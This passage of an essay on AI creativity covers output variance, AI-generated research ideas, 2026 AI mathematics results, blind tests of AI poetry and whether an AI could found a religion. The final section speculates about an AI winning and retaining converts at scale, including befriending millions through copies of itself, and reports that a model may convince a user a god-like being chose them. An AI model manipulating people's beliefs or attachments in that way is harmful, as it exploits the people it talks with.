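*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that models are similar because companies train them on overlapping web text, with the same basic objective of predicting the next piece of text, and then refine them by similar methods.

### What sameness means for outstanding work

A model can therefore beat most people on single answers while its answers vary less than theirs, since the first finding is about the average and the second is about the spread. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 7, and an AI's follow one with an average of 84 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If one person and the AI each give one answer, the AI's will score higher about 70% of the time. But a score of 94 is two standard deviations above the human average and four above the AI's. About one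 person in 44 would score at least that high, compared with about one AI answer in 32,000.

Readers remember the best poems of a century and forget the average ones, so variation in quality matters more in the arts than in fields such as customer service. A machine that improved the average poem but never wrote an exceptional one would have little effect on literary history.

The AI in this example could still produce 32,000 answers in an afternoon. If people and the AI gave the same number of answers, the people's best would be better, but in practice the AI might find its one exceptional answer anyway. For that to work, the answers have to differ enough for a rare good one to turn up, and something has to recognise it. A program can do this for a word list or a formal proof. Similarly, AlphaGo's own network gave move 37 a very low probability, but the search found it because the program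 could evaluate positions so well. If the answers were poems, most of the 32,000 would go unread, so an exceptional one could be missed.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Scientific ideas are an intermediate case, because people can judge them on paper and then carry them out. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts in language technology to rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the people's. The AI system had generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed the duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked the rest.

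In the sequel, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written either by an expert or by the AI. Reviewers then judged the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score, on a ten-point scale:

| Quality | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
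| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

On effectiveness, the AI's ideas had led 6.00 to 4.83 on paper. After the experiments they trailed 4.13 to 4.78, though a difference that small could be chance. The ideas had barely changed, but reviewers could now see results instead of guessing. The AI's selection process may have made the drop larger, since an imperfect judge also picks ideas that only look impressive.

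These ideas came from a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. Judging ideas on paper remains a problem, and AI reviewers aren't an obvious solution. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers of papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

### What mathematicians make of the 2026 proofs

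Mathematics avoids much of this problem, but a correct proof need not contain a new idea. In February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, The Indian Express, 2026).

Three months later, OpenAI published a result that made this position harder to hold. It concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model found a construction that exceeds this limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified it and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton improved it, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. The columnist, a mathematician,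 admits that three years earlier he had assumed language models were incapable of original mathematical thinking.

A week after the announcement, human mathematicians adapted the proof's central technique to settle another well-known question, the sum-product conjecture. This is probably the best evidence so far that a machine has contributed an idea and not just an answer, because the technique worked on more than one problem. But Trefor Bazett, in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, stresses that the AI's result built on the work of many earlier mathematicians.

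The mathematician Levent Alpöge later credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with helping him find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three dimensions. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of problem.

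Boden associates transformation with astonishment at an idea that seems impossible. A counterexample to something experts had believed for decades can cause that astonishment without changing any rules. The unit-distance construction follows the existing rules of geometry and was always there to find, so in Boden's terms it is exploration. The technique might still lead to something larger.

Mathematicians' descriptions mostly fit this view. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who says that in his area the best models are "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute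 of Science says in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that OpenAI's internal model has "solved entire research programmes", though a research programme consists of questions that people had already thought worth asking.

A mathematician with 45 years' experience makes a similar distinction in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*. His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. He thinks current AI might have sped up its invention but probably couldn't have invented it alone, because it wouldn't have known which questions to ask. This is his opinion, and mathematicians' opinions about the limits of AI have recently become outdated quickly.

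None of these mathematicians credits a machine with a new concept on the scale of Bombelli's numbers or Lobachevsky's geometry. One reason may be that nobody has had time to find one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that AI companies have released papers that people find almost impenetrable. OpenAI claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has firm mathematical foundations. It has not published the 1,147-page proof. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed that he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in roughly 250,000 pages. OpenAI has retracted some of its 722 manuscripts because of mistakes.

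A quarter of a million pages could contain a powerful new concept, or equally just an enormous number of routine steps that no human had the patience to take. Readers can find out only by extracting an idea and using it elsewhere, as they did with the unit-distance proof. So far, no AI result is clearly transformational, but such judgments can take a long time, as when mathematicians took more than two centuries to accept √−1.

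### Whether training on human work sets a limit

Many people think that AI systems will never produce a transformation. They argue that a language model learns the patterns in human writing and generates more text with the same patterns, so it can combine human ideas in new ways but has no source for an idea that wasn't already among them. Haipeng Shen, who worked on the word-list study, told HKU Bulletin that language models should, on average, score the same as people because they learn from people.

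Shen's remark is about averages, and an average doesn't limit the best result. A child who learns addition from a few hundred examples can add two numbers that nobody has ever added. Similarly, the methods people have used can produce far more than people have made with them. Nobody had made the unit-distance construction before, so the argument fails if it means that machines can produce nothing new. It could still be right that they can't produce new concepts or new rules.

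Self-play is one reply to the narrower claim that human examples limit AI. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so human examples can't have limited it. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can likewise take language models beyond what people have tried. This reply is strong wherever results can be checked reliably. But AlphaZero never changed the rules of chess, and it had no way of discovering that another game would be more interesting.

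Evolution did change the rules. It produced eyes, wings and eventually human brains through random variation and selection, with no examples to copy. The evolutionary programs Boden describes imitate this by altering their own rules at random, keeping the best results and altering those again. Some of them produced images so unlike their predecessors that viewers couldn't see the connection. But a person had to choose the best images in each generation, and Boden says that changing the rules is easier than stating what makes a change worth keeping. Natural selection didn't need anyone to state this, because organisms that didn't work died.

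Human artists also learn from earlier human work. Boden notes that people normally pick up their styles of thinking from their culture, and nobody concludes that they can't change those styles. As a boy, Pablo Picasso learned academic painting from his father, an art teacher, and in his mid-teens he was painting conventional religious scenes. In 1907 he painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which broke with the traditional treatment of perspective and the human body. He had been looking at ancient Iberian sculpture and African masks, so a combination of existing traditions helped produce a transformation. An AI trained on images from all three traditions has that material too.

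Picasso also had a body and a life to draw on, and researchers cited by Neuroscience News think language models may never reach human-level creativity without them. Lacking a body and a life would explain a lack of motive or subject matter better than an inability to change rules. Bolyai and Lobachevsky hardly needed bodily experience to drop an assumption about parallel lines.

A more practical difficulty is that work that breaks the rules usually looks bad when judged by them. Lean can check a proof about any newly defined object, but not whether the definition was worth making. Several of Picasso's friends disliked *Les Demoiselles*, and he didn't exhibit it publicly until 1916. A reward model trained on the tastes of gallery visitors in 1907 would probably have given it a low score and steered him back towards religious scenes.

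## Whether an AI could write great poetry

When people say that an AI can write poetry, they may mean that readers can't tell its poems from human ones, that readers like them, that experts rate them highly, or that they are great. None of these claims implies the next. Readers may be unable to tell two poems apart because both are dull. Millions of people like the verses in greeting cards, which few critics admire. Critics can also admire work that doesn't last. Robert Southey was Britain's Poet Laureate for thirty years, but most people who know his work today know only the story of the three bears.

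### Blind tests of AI poems

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of whether readers can recognise AI poetry. According to Nature Asia's *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (2024), a press release in Japanese and English, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet, such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the same poet's style. They guessed whether a person or the AI had written each poem, and were right slightly less than half the time. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those given no information about who wrote the poems rated the AI's higher.

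The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who also reviewed Bostrom's book, went through all fifty AI poems. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he reports finding hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in them. One contains the line "That helps us to cope and to cope." One supposed imitation of Chaucer was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Most of the others used four-line stanzas with very simple rhyme schemes, even in imitations of Walt Whitman, who is famous for free verse.

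Davis found that a crude rule could distinguish ChatGPT's poems from the human ones. It classifies a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a single couplet, a Shakespearean sonnet or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time, and most of the human poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's sonnets. So the poems were easy to distinguish, but the participants didn't know what to look for. Over 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, although those with more experience did no better.

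Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, tested GPT-4.5 Preview, a much newer model than ChatGPT-3.5, on Czech poetry, which it had presumably seen much less of than English poetry. They gave the model the beginning of a poem and asked for another stanza. Then 126 readers saw either the AI's stanza or the one the poet had written. The readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time, close to the 46.6% of Porter and Machery's readers. They also liked the AI's stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on average on a five-point scale starting at zero, compared with 1.4 for the poets'.

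When readers score below 50%, they seem to notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery's readers complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense, and apparently thought a machine had written them. The Czech readers also found the AI's stanzas more sensible. One of the human poems, by Marie Iljašenko, describes two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum near a war memorial. It is in free verse, but the AI continued it in rhyme and used the clichés of love poetry. Readers saw the stanzas without the rest of the poem, which may also have hurt the human ones more.

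Readers with literary training haven't done much better in the tests from 2026. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) describe a seven-month workshop in which they taught GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry. They would explain a principle, ask for poems, criticise the drafts and ask for revisions, and the model then summarised the lesson for later sessions. It never managed consistent rhyme and metre, but its free verse developed a recognisable style. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They judged the poets' work to be human 54% of the time and the AI's 52% of the time. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the AI's favour to 18 in the poets', so the test can't rule out a modest ability to tell them apart.

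In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry judged 54% of the AI poems they read to be human work, but only 42.5% of the human poems. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) found that AI and human haiku got similar ratings, and that readers were often unsure which was which.

Passing for human is still a low standard. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reports that five students of Korean literature ranked poems by people and by GPT-5.2 on how naturally they read as human work, and that the students agreed only modestly. Tohar and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the two groups of poems are equal in literary value. After the workshop, a commercial publisher released a book of Naomi Efron's poems, which shows that an editor thought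 them worth printing.

Literary prizes are weak evidence too. Rie Qudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 for a novel and said that about 5% of its text came from ChatGPT. But she had used it mainly for a chatbot character's replies, and the judges awarded the prize for the whole novel, most of which didn't come from ChatGPT.

### What expert readers prefer

The most informative comparison of expert and ordinary taste uses prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Both sides received the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account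 of what should happen in the passage. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, and no writer judged their own work.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's passage over the human one.

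| Readers and question | AI with instructions and samples only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The study gives the results before fine-tuning as odds ratios. The middle column shows these converted to percentages, using the method that reproduces the study's own percentages for the fine-tuned models.

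Before fine-tuning, general readers preferred the AI's writing, while experts who read the same passages clearly preferred the humans'. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI's writing too, although only narrowly on quality. Fine-tuning removed many of the habits that made the text sound like AI, and the share of AI passages that a leading detection program recognised fell from 97% to 3%. The researchers attribute part of the experts' earlier dislike to clichés.

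This suggests that banal AI poems may reflect a chatbot's default style more than the limits of the underlying model. Most poems have fewer than 450 words, so their length doesn't prevent the finding from applying to poetry. A poet's collected works are usually much shorter than a novelist's, but the amount of training text made little difference among the 30 authors.

Other features of the experiment apply less well to great poetry. The instructions specified what should happen in the passage, so neither the AI nor the human writers had to find something worth writing about, which can be most of the work in a short poem. The AI also competed against talented writers who were imitating someone else, and nobody compared it with Rushdie or Han Kang at their best. Most importantly, the task rewarded closeness to an existing style, whereas Whitman's reputation rests partly on having written in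 a style that was new.

The study also helps show whose ratings could be used to train a machine poet. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers' agreement about quality was only 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, while experts' agreement was 0.41 and 0.67. A company that collected ratings from the public would therefore get noisy data, and the average would favour what the public likes. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz in which over 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

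### Cowen and Altman on the best poems

In an October 2025 interview with Sam Altman for Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen guessed that within a year some model would write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. On a scale from 1 to 10, he expected AI poetry to reach 8.8 within a few years, but he wasn't sure it would ever reach 10. Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care."

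The year covered by Cowen's prediction ends on 17 October 2026. The blind tests can't show whether he was right, because none of them compared a current model's poems with Neruda's.

He has two reasons for doubting the 10. Training relies heavily on rubrics, and the best poems may have some quality that no rubric captures. He also worries about asking living poets to grade the machine if none of them writes 10s. "You don't have William Wordsworth working for OpenAI," he said. Altman answered that someone who can't write a 10 may still be able to recognise one, and that this might be all a company needs.

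Second Voice's *Only Broken Vessels Prove the Clay*, an essay by a poet who is optimistic about AI, develops Cowen's point about rubrics. Critics can state what makes a poem an 8, such as command of technique and fresh imagery, and apply those standards fairly consistently. A poem that deserves a 10 forces them to change the standards. They can write the change into a rubric only after the poem exists, so a machine that learned from the rubric would always lag behind the latest change.

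The essay goes too far when it says that a 10 can be recognized by the resistance it meets. It cites John Coltrane's album *A Love Supreme*, which it says many listeners found unlistenable. But the album sold well, and the jazz magazine DownBeat gave it five stars when it came out in 1965. Most poems that readers dislike are bad, so a judge who took dislike as a sign of greatness would nearly always be wrong.

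Altman's reply answers part of the worry about rubrics. People often recognise a good line before they can say what is good about it, and a reward model can be trained on their choices without stated criteria. His reply is also plausible because many excellent critics can't write poetry. It works less well for poems that are unlike anything the judges know. The editors of Emily Dickinson's first book, published in 1890, admired her poems enough to publish them but smoothed out her rhymes and punctuation because they thought some of her best effects were mistakes.

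Cowen added that perhaps humanity decides what a 10 is only collectively, through a process "a little mysterious and history-laden". Altman thought this process, whatever it is, could also give an AI a signal. But a poet's reputation takes decades to form, so the signal would come slowly.

An AI could instead learn from existing judgments of poetry. Researchers could show it thousands of poems from the 1850s and train it to predict which ones people still read. They would have to hide which poems lasted, since language models have already been trained on the anthologies. Even then, the model could have trouble evaluating a new kind of poem, just as a judge trained on the tastes of 1907 would have had trouble with Picasso.

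The two men may also mean different things by a 10. Altman spoke of a 10 "on its technical merits", while Cowen meant a poem as good as Neruda's best, so he might give a technically flawless poem only an 8.8.

### Who decides that a poem is great

In *How long until AI writes a great poem?*, published in The Common Reader, the critic Henry Oliver describes how people collectively decide which poetry is great. Strong poets keep earlier poems alive by imitating and departing from them. Critics and scholars compare works and explain how they achieve their effects. Ordinary readers, whom Samuel Johnson called common readers, also help decide. People sometimes recognise a poet's greatness while the poet is alive, as Oliver says they did with Wordsworth. But nobody fully understands how the decision comes about.

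Oliver points out that Altman's approach could use the responses of critics and readers but would leave out the poets. Influencing other poets is a demanding test, but an AI poem could in principle pass it, as the unit-distance proof passed a similar one among mathematicians. If poets began to borrow from Naomi Efron, or to write against her, we would learn more about her than from a blind test with fifty readers, because poets have little reason to borrow from a poem that is merely pleasant.

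An AI may already have written a great poem, if this long process only reveals a poem's greatness rather than creating it. Dickinson wrote almost 1,800 poems and published about ten, and most people would say that the others were already great while they lay in her room. Users have asked chatbots for an enormous number of poems, read them once and forgotten them, and a great one could be among them unnoticed. This is unlikely given the quality of the AI poems that people have studied, and Oliver says that current AI poetry isn't good enough.

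If a poem's greatness is instead the standing that poets, critics and readers give it, no new poem is great yet, whoever wrote it. An AI's poem could then fail to become great regardless of its words, because people might deny it that standing once they know an AI wrote it.

### Whether a great poem needs a life behind it

Many people think that such a refusal would be justified. A machine may or may not be able to learn to write about grief without having grieved. The present argument is that its poem would lack something even if every word were perfect:

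1. A great poem is, among other things, one person telling others what something was like.
2. Nobody can do that without having lived through something.
3. An AI has not lived through anything.
4. So an AI can't write a great poem, whatever words it produces.

Second Voice gives the example of Paul Celan, a Jewish poet who survived the Holocaust and wrote that no one bears witness for the witness. The essay argues that without his life behind it, the line would lose "its right to speak these particular words". This seems right about Celan, since the same line from a chatbot would be a rather presumptuous aphorism about witnesses.

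The argument's first premise is much less plausible as a claim about all great poems. In Robert Browning's "My Last Duchess", a duke hints that he had his wife killed. Browning had no such experience and didn't present the poem as a report of one. Second Voice itself mentions Homer's epics, which grew out of an oral tradition without a single author, and "Kubla Khan", which Coleridge said had come to him in an opium dream.

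Anonymous poems show that readers needn't know anything about the poet. Nobody knows who wrote "Western Wind", a four-line English lyric from around 1500 in which someone far from home longs to be back in bed with a lover. A defender of the argument can reply that readers still assume there was such a person, and would feel cheated if they learned there had been nobody.

Literary hoaxes can test whether a poem's greatness depends on the person behind it, since the supposed author doesn't exist. In 1943, two Australian poets who disliked modern verse, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, invented a dead mechanic called Ern Malley. They said they had put together his complete works in an afternoon, partly by opening books at random, and had made sure the poems had no coherent theme. A magazine editor published them as the work of a genius. The hoax humiliated him, but the American poet John Ashbery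 admired the poems, and an anthology of modern Australian poetry later printed them all.

A hoax from the 1990s ended differently. American magazines published poems by Araki Yasusada, supposedly a survivor of Hiroshima, until it emerged that he had never existed. Some readers continued to defend them, but many editors felt the poems had lost their point. The words hadn't changed in either hoax, but Yasusada's poems, unlike Ern Malley's, had depended on a serious claim about what had happened to someone.

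So the argument holds for poems that readers take as testimony, such as Celan's, which an AI couldn't write in the sense that matters. It fails for many other poems, and doesn't rule out an AI writing "Kubla Khan".

### What an AI label does to readers

One can still hold that part of every poem is its provenance, meaning who or what made it and what the audience believes about that. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that whether something is art depends on the theories, history and institutions around it, so two objects that look exactly alike can be different works. Similarly, in everyday life, if you learned that your husband's secretary had written his love letter to you, you would think you had lost something real, even though the words were the same.

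Experiments confirm that beliefs about the author affect how people respond to a poem. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some participants that a person had written the poems and told others that an AI had. Poems labelled as an AI's work got lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label must have caused the difference.

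Marklová and colleagues found a bigger gap, but it is harder to interpret. Their readers rated stanzas 2.3 on average when they believed a person had written them and 1.0 when they believed AI had. Nobody told the readers who wrote each stanza, so they may have disliked a stanza first and then attributed it to AI. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, people also couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones, and on average they liked the AI images more.

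These results don't show whether the lower ratings are fair. A reader who thinks a poem has less rhythm because a machine wrote it is mistaken, since the rhythm is in the words, but a reader who finds it less moving for that reason may not be. Names of human poets also affect people's judgement. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which the students received a sonnet by John Donne coldly and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. Orwell thought most of the students would have been awed by Donne's name.

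Altman's prediction that readers won't care goes beyond this evidence. He compares poetry to chess, where people still want to beat other people and soon get bored of watching two machines play. But chess is a contest, and a reader of poetry isn't trying to beat anyone. Oliver also doubts the comparison and thinks people will have to find out by experience. A label that lowers a poem's rating doesn't reduce it to nothing. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports a similar penalty in creative writing and says the penalty could persist, shrink or even reverse as AI writing becomes common.

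Altman has also bet that human-made work will go up dramatically in value, according to The Decoder. He could be right even if AI poems are superb. People already pay more for a handmade table than for an equally good one from a factory.

A poem could sometimes be more interesting because a machine wrote it. One of Naomi Efron's poems begins, in translation, "The first time I said 'I', / It sounded like someone else." This would be a fairly familiar thought about identity from a human poet, but it is more interesting from a system that learned to say "I" from other people's sentences. Tohar and colleagues think that such self-reference narrows the difference between humans and machines. These lines are weak evidence for that, because people have written a great deal about machines that wonder who they are, and a language model can imitate it. But a future system that did have experiences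 could write about some that no human poet has had.

### A poem beyond human greatness

A reader of Oliver's essay asks in the comments how people would react if an AI wrote a 12, a 15 or a 40. The easiest case to imagine is a poem that is better by existing standards. Horace complained that even Homer nods, and Johnson said of *Paradise Lost* that nobody ever wished it longer. A superintelligence might write an epic in which every page was as good as Homer's best. Readers would easily appreciate it, since they already love those pages of Homer.

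An AI might also write poems for a single reader. A poem that drew on your own memories, such as what your grandmother called you and how her kitchen smelled, could move you more than any other poem. Personal information did little to make AI more persuasive about politics, but a poem can use details that would be irrelevant in an argument about taxes. However, such a poem might mean almost nothing to anyone else. Poets and critics couldn't confirm that it was great, and it could hardly become part of a tradition.

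Other improvements in a writer's ability would not much change the experience of reading, because readers would miss them. James Joyce filled *Finnegans Wake* with puns from dozens of languages, and few people finish it. A superintelligence could presumably write a lyric with a second meaning in each of twenty languages, but a reader who knew two of them would miss most of those meanings and might rate the poem a 9.

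People can learn to read better, though. Wordsworth said that an original author has to create the taste by which readers will enjoy him. Hopkins's poems, which disgusted some of Richards's students, are now widely anthologized. Chess grandmasters seem to have picked up new ideas from AlphaZero just by studying its moves. A superintelligence could write a series of easier poems, each preparing readers for the next, until they could appreciate one they would have found meaningless at the start.

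There may be poems that humans could never understand, however much they prepared. Oliver thinks that AIs will probably be best at writing poetry for each other. Rating such a poem a 40 would be odd, like calling a joke hilarious when nobody can get it. A poem, unlike a formal proof, has to affect a reader, and the only readers of this one would be machines. They might praise it for reasons as shallow as people's reasons for liking greeting cards. Oliver asks what human poets will learn from the AI ones. If human poets began borrowing from poems they only half understood, that would be some reason to believe the machines' praise.

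## Whether an AI could found a religion

A religion needs followers to exist, unlike a poem, which can lie unread for years, as many of Emily Dickinson's did. An AI can already write religious texts, but a religion also needs rituals, a community, people who make sacrifices for it and a way of passing it on to their children. These depend much more on people's time and attachments than on how clever the founder is, so a superintelligence may have less of an advantage in founding a religion than in mathematics.

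Founding a religion also differs from being worshipped. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski set up a church called Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godlike AI. That AI had no part in founding the church, since it didn't exist yet. Conversely, an AI could found a religion whose followers didn't worship it. Muslims, for example, revere Muhammad but don't worship him. To count as the founder, the AI would have to originate the doctrine and get people to organise around it. If a person asks a chatbot for a creed and then recruits the followers, the person is the founder, even though the chatbot wrote the creed.

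### A sutra from ChatGPT

*The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) is a close reading of twelve verses that OpenAI's ChatGPT o3 produced in April 2025. In a 29-turn conversation, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who works part-time for Google, first discussed the philosophy of mind with the model. He then invited it to play "the being it wants to become" and to imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. Finally, he asked it to recite Maitreya's message to humanity, in a text so alien and beautiful that no living person could fully understand it. He generated four answers and chose one for its striking imagery and apparent depth.

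The verses mix Buddhist ideas with physics and computing. Shanahan and his co-authors, one of them a well-known scholar of Buddhism, read them as evoking emptiness, the doctrine that nothing exists independently of other things. They base their reading on a mantra of four syllables, which the sutra explains as a fracture, a mirror, lightning and a hush. They take these as stages of a story in which the world divides into self and other, the mind turns to look at itself, insight comes in a flash, and silence follows. They also find a coded account of how language models work. One verse mentions "a library in which every book is the first half of your autobiography", which they connect with the texts a model learns from before it writes anything.

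The sutra's wording is original. When the researchers searched the internet for 27 of its unusual phrases, 21 had no matches. But they say its philosophical ideas are common in Buddhist literature, so in Boden's terms the sutra looks more like a combination of existing ideas than a new doctrine.

The commentary makes a good case that the sutra is worth studying, but we can't tell from it how much is due to the quality of the text and how much to the skill of the commentators. Readers who expect depth often find it, as Ern Malley's editor did. Shanahan and colleagues didn't test for this, but one could do so by giving other Buddhist scholars the three rejected sutras and a few human imitations, without saying which was which.

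They might not mind much, because they make no claim about whether the meaning comes from the model, the prompts, the training texts or the readers. They think a text gains meaning and value according to the depth of the commentary it attracts, and they advise finding one worthwhile text and savouring it. If they are right, careful readers are much scarcer than scripture. Anyone could generate 400 more sutras, but one scholar would need 33 years to study them at a month each.

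Buddhism can absorb such a text more easily than some religions can. Tibetan tradition accepts "revealed treasures", hidden teachings that special individuals discover, whereas mainstream Islam holds that Muhammad was the last prophet. Even so, Shanahan and colleagues don't call the verses a sutra in the traditional sense, and they compare this use of AI to a potent, mind-altering drug. They warn that if a user wants to believe a god-like being has chosen them to deliver its message, the model may well convince them that it has. They recommend regular "reality checks" with family, friends or human teachers.

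*Why I Co-Authored a Book with ChatGPT* (Metzl, 2026) describes a simpler experiment. Metzl asked GPT-5 to draw on all of human history, including religion and philosophy, and write the ten rules most likely to bring love, peace and justice if everyone followed them. The rules include treating every being with compassion, sharing generously, and seeking to understand others before judging them. Metzl has turned them into a book, *The AI Ten Commandments*, which names GPT-5 as co-author.

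Few people would object to any of GPT-5's ten rules, which makes them a weak basis for a religion. The biblical commandments also tell people to keep the Sabbath and make no idols, which visibly sets followers apart from their neighbours. Metzl asked for rules that would suit everyone, so GPT-5 had no reason to propose one that would set people apart, such as a dietary law. It could probably write a much stricter code on request, but somebody would still have to persuade people to live by it.

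### Friends before doctrine

In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small group in California that was trying to convert people to the teachings of Sun Myung Moon, a Korean preacher. Its missionary, Young Oon Kim, had failed to win converts with lectures and press releases. Her first American converts were neighbours who had befriended her, followed by some of their husbands and the husbands' workmates. Lofland and Stark concluded that people mostly joined when their ties to members became stronger than their ties to outsiders. Many had found the doctrine odd at first and came to believe it after making friends in the group.

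Stark later cited similar evidence from Mormon missionaries. About one in a thousand of their door-to-door calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with about half of first meetings in the home of the person's Mormon friend or relative.

Growth through friends is slow, but it compounds. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Stark supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. After d decades there would be

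1,000 × 1.4<sup>d</sup>

Rodney Stark modelled the growth of early Christianity by assuming that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. That gives about 7,500 in the year 100, 218,000 in 200, 6.3 million in 300 and 33.9 million in 350, more than half the population Stark assumed for the Roman Empire. This growth doesn't require mass conversions, because 40% a decade is only 3.4% a year, which a congregation of 100 reaches with a net gain of three or four people. The starting number and the rate are guesses that fit historians' rough estimates, so the calculation shows that steady growth through families and friends would have been enough, not that Christianity actually grew this way. Stark thought the rate plausible because the Mormon church had grown by about 43% a decade for a century.

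Even at the missionaries' worst rate, one convert per thousand strangers, an AI that talked to a billion people would gain a million converts with no more skill than a human missionary. Its advantage would again be throughput, as in the contests with debaters. But the Mormons' converts met a congregation, and the AI's converts might leave without one. If 30% left each year, about 28,000 would remain after ten years. People often leave new religions. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, found that about 90% of those who attended the Moon movement's residential workshops near London in 1979 did not join, and most of those who did had left within a few years.

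The AI could also befriend potential converts itself. In 2018 the communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated that two people need to spend more than 200 hours together to become close friends. A superintelligence couldn't reduce the time a person needs by thinking faster, but copies of it could spend those hours with millions of people at once, which no human missionary has been able to do. A friendship with a machine, however, doesn't introduce the convert to other believers.

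### What followers give up

Anyone can claim to believe something, so listeners look for signs that the speaker means it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people find a belief more credible when its holders do things that would seem harmful or wasteful to someone who didn't believe it. If someone tells you that a blue mushroom is safe, you will be more willing to try one after watching them eat one. Fasting, celibacy and giving away property can make a religion more credible in the same way. In Henrich's mathematical model, a belief and a practice that demands sacrifice can sustain each other, because the practice makes the belief credible to learners, who then adopt both.

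Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found some support for this in the records of 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more, such as giving up alcohol or private possessions, tended to last longer. The same demands didn't help secular communes. Strict rules may have helped religious communes partly by discouraging half-hearted people from joining.

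An AI seems to have little to sacrifice. Its money belongs to its owners. It could accept deletion, but it would lose little if a copy existed somewhere. Permanent deletion might count as a sacrifice, but only to people who think the AI can suffer.

Followers can make the sacrifices, though. A convert who leaves a good job for the faith makes it more credible to the next convert, no matter who wrote the doctrine. The AI would mainly need to find a few people willing to go first among hundreds of millions of users.

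An AI could help considerably with ritual. It could design a hundred versions of a service, have different congregations try them, and keep the ones that brought the most people back. It would have results within months, but they wouldn't show which version would still matter to people after fifty years. Humans would still have to do the kneeling and fasting, and the physical part seems to matter. In Mauritius, Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues found that people who had just taken part in a painful Hindu ritual, or watched one, gave more to charity than people who had attended a collective prayer.

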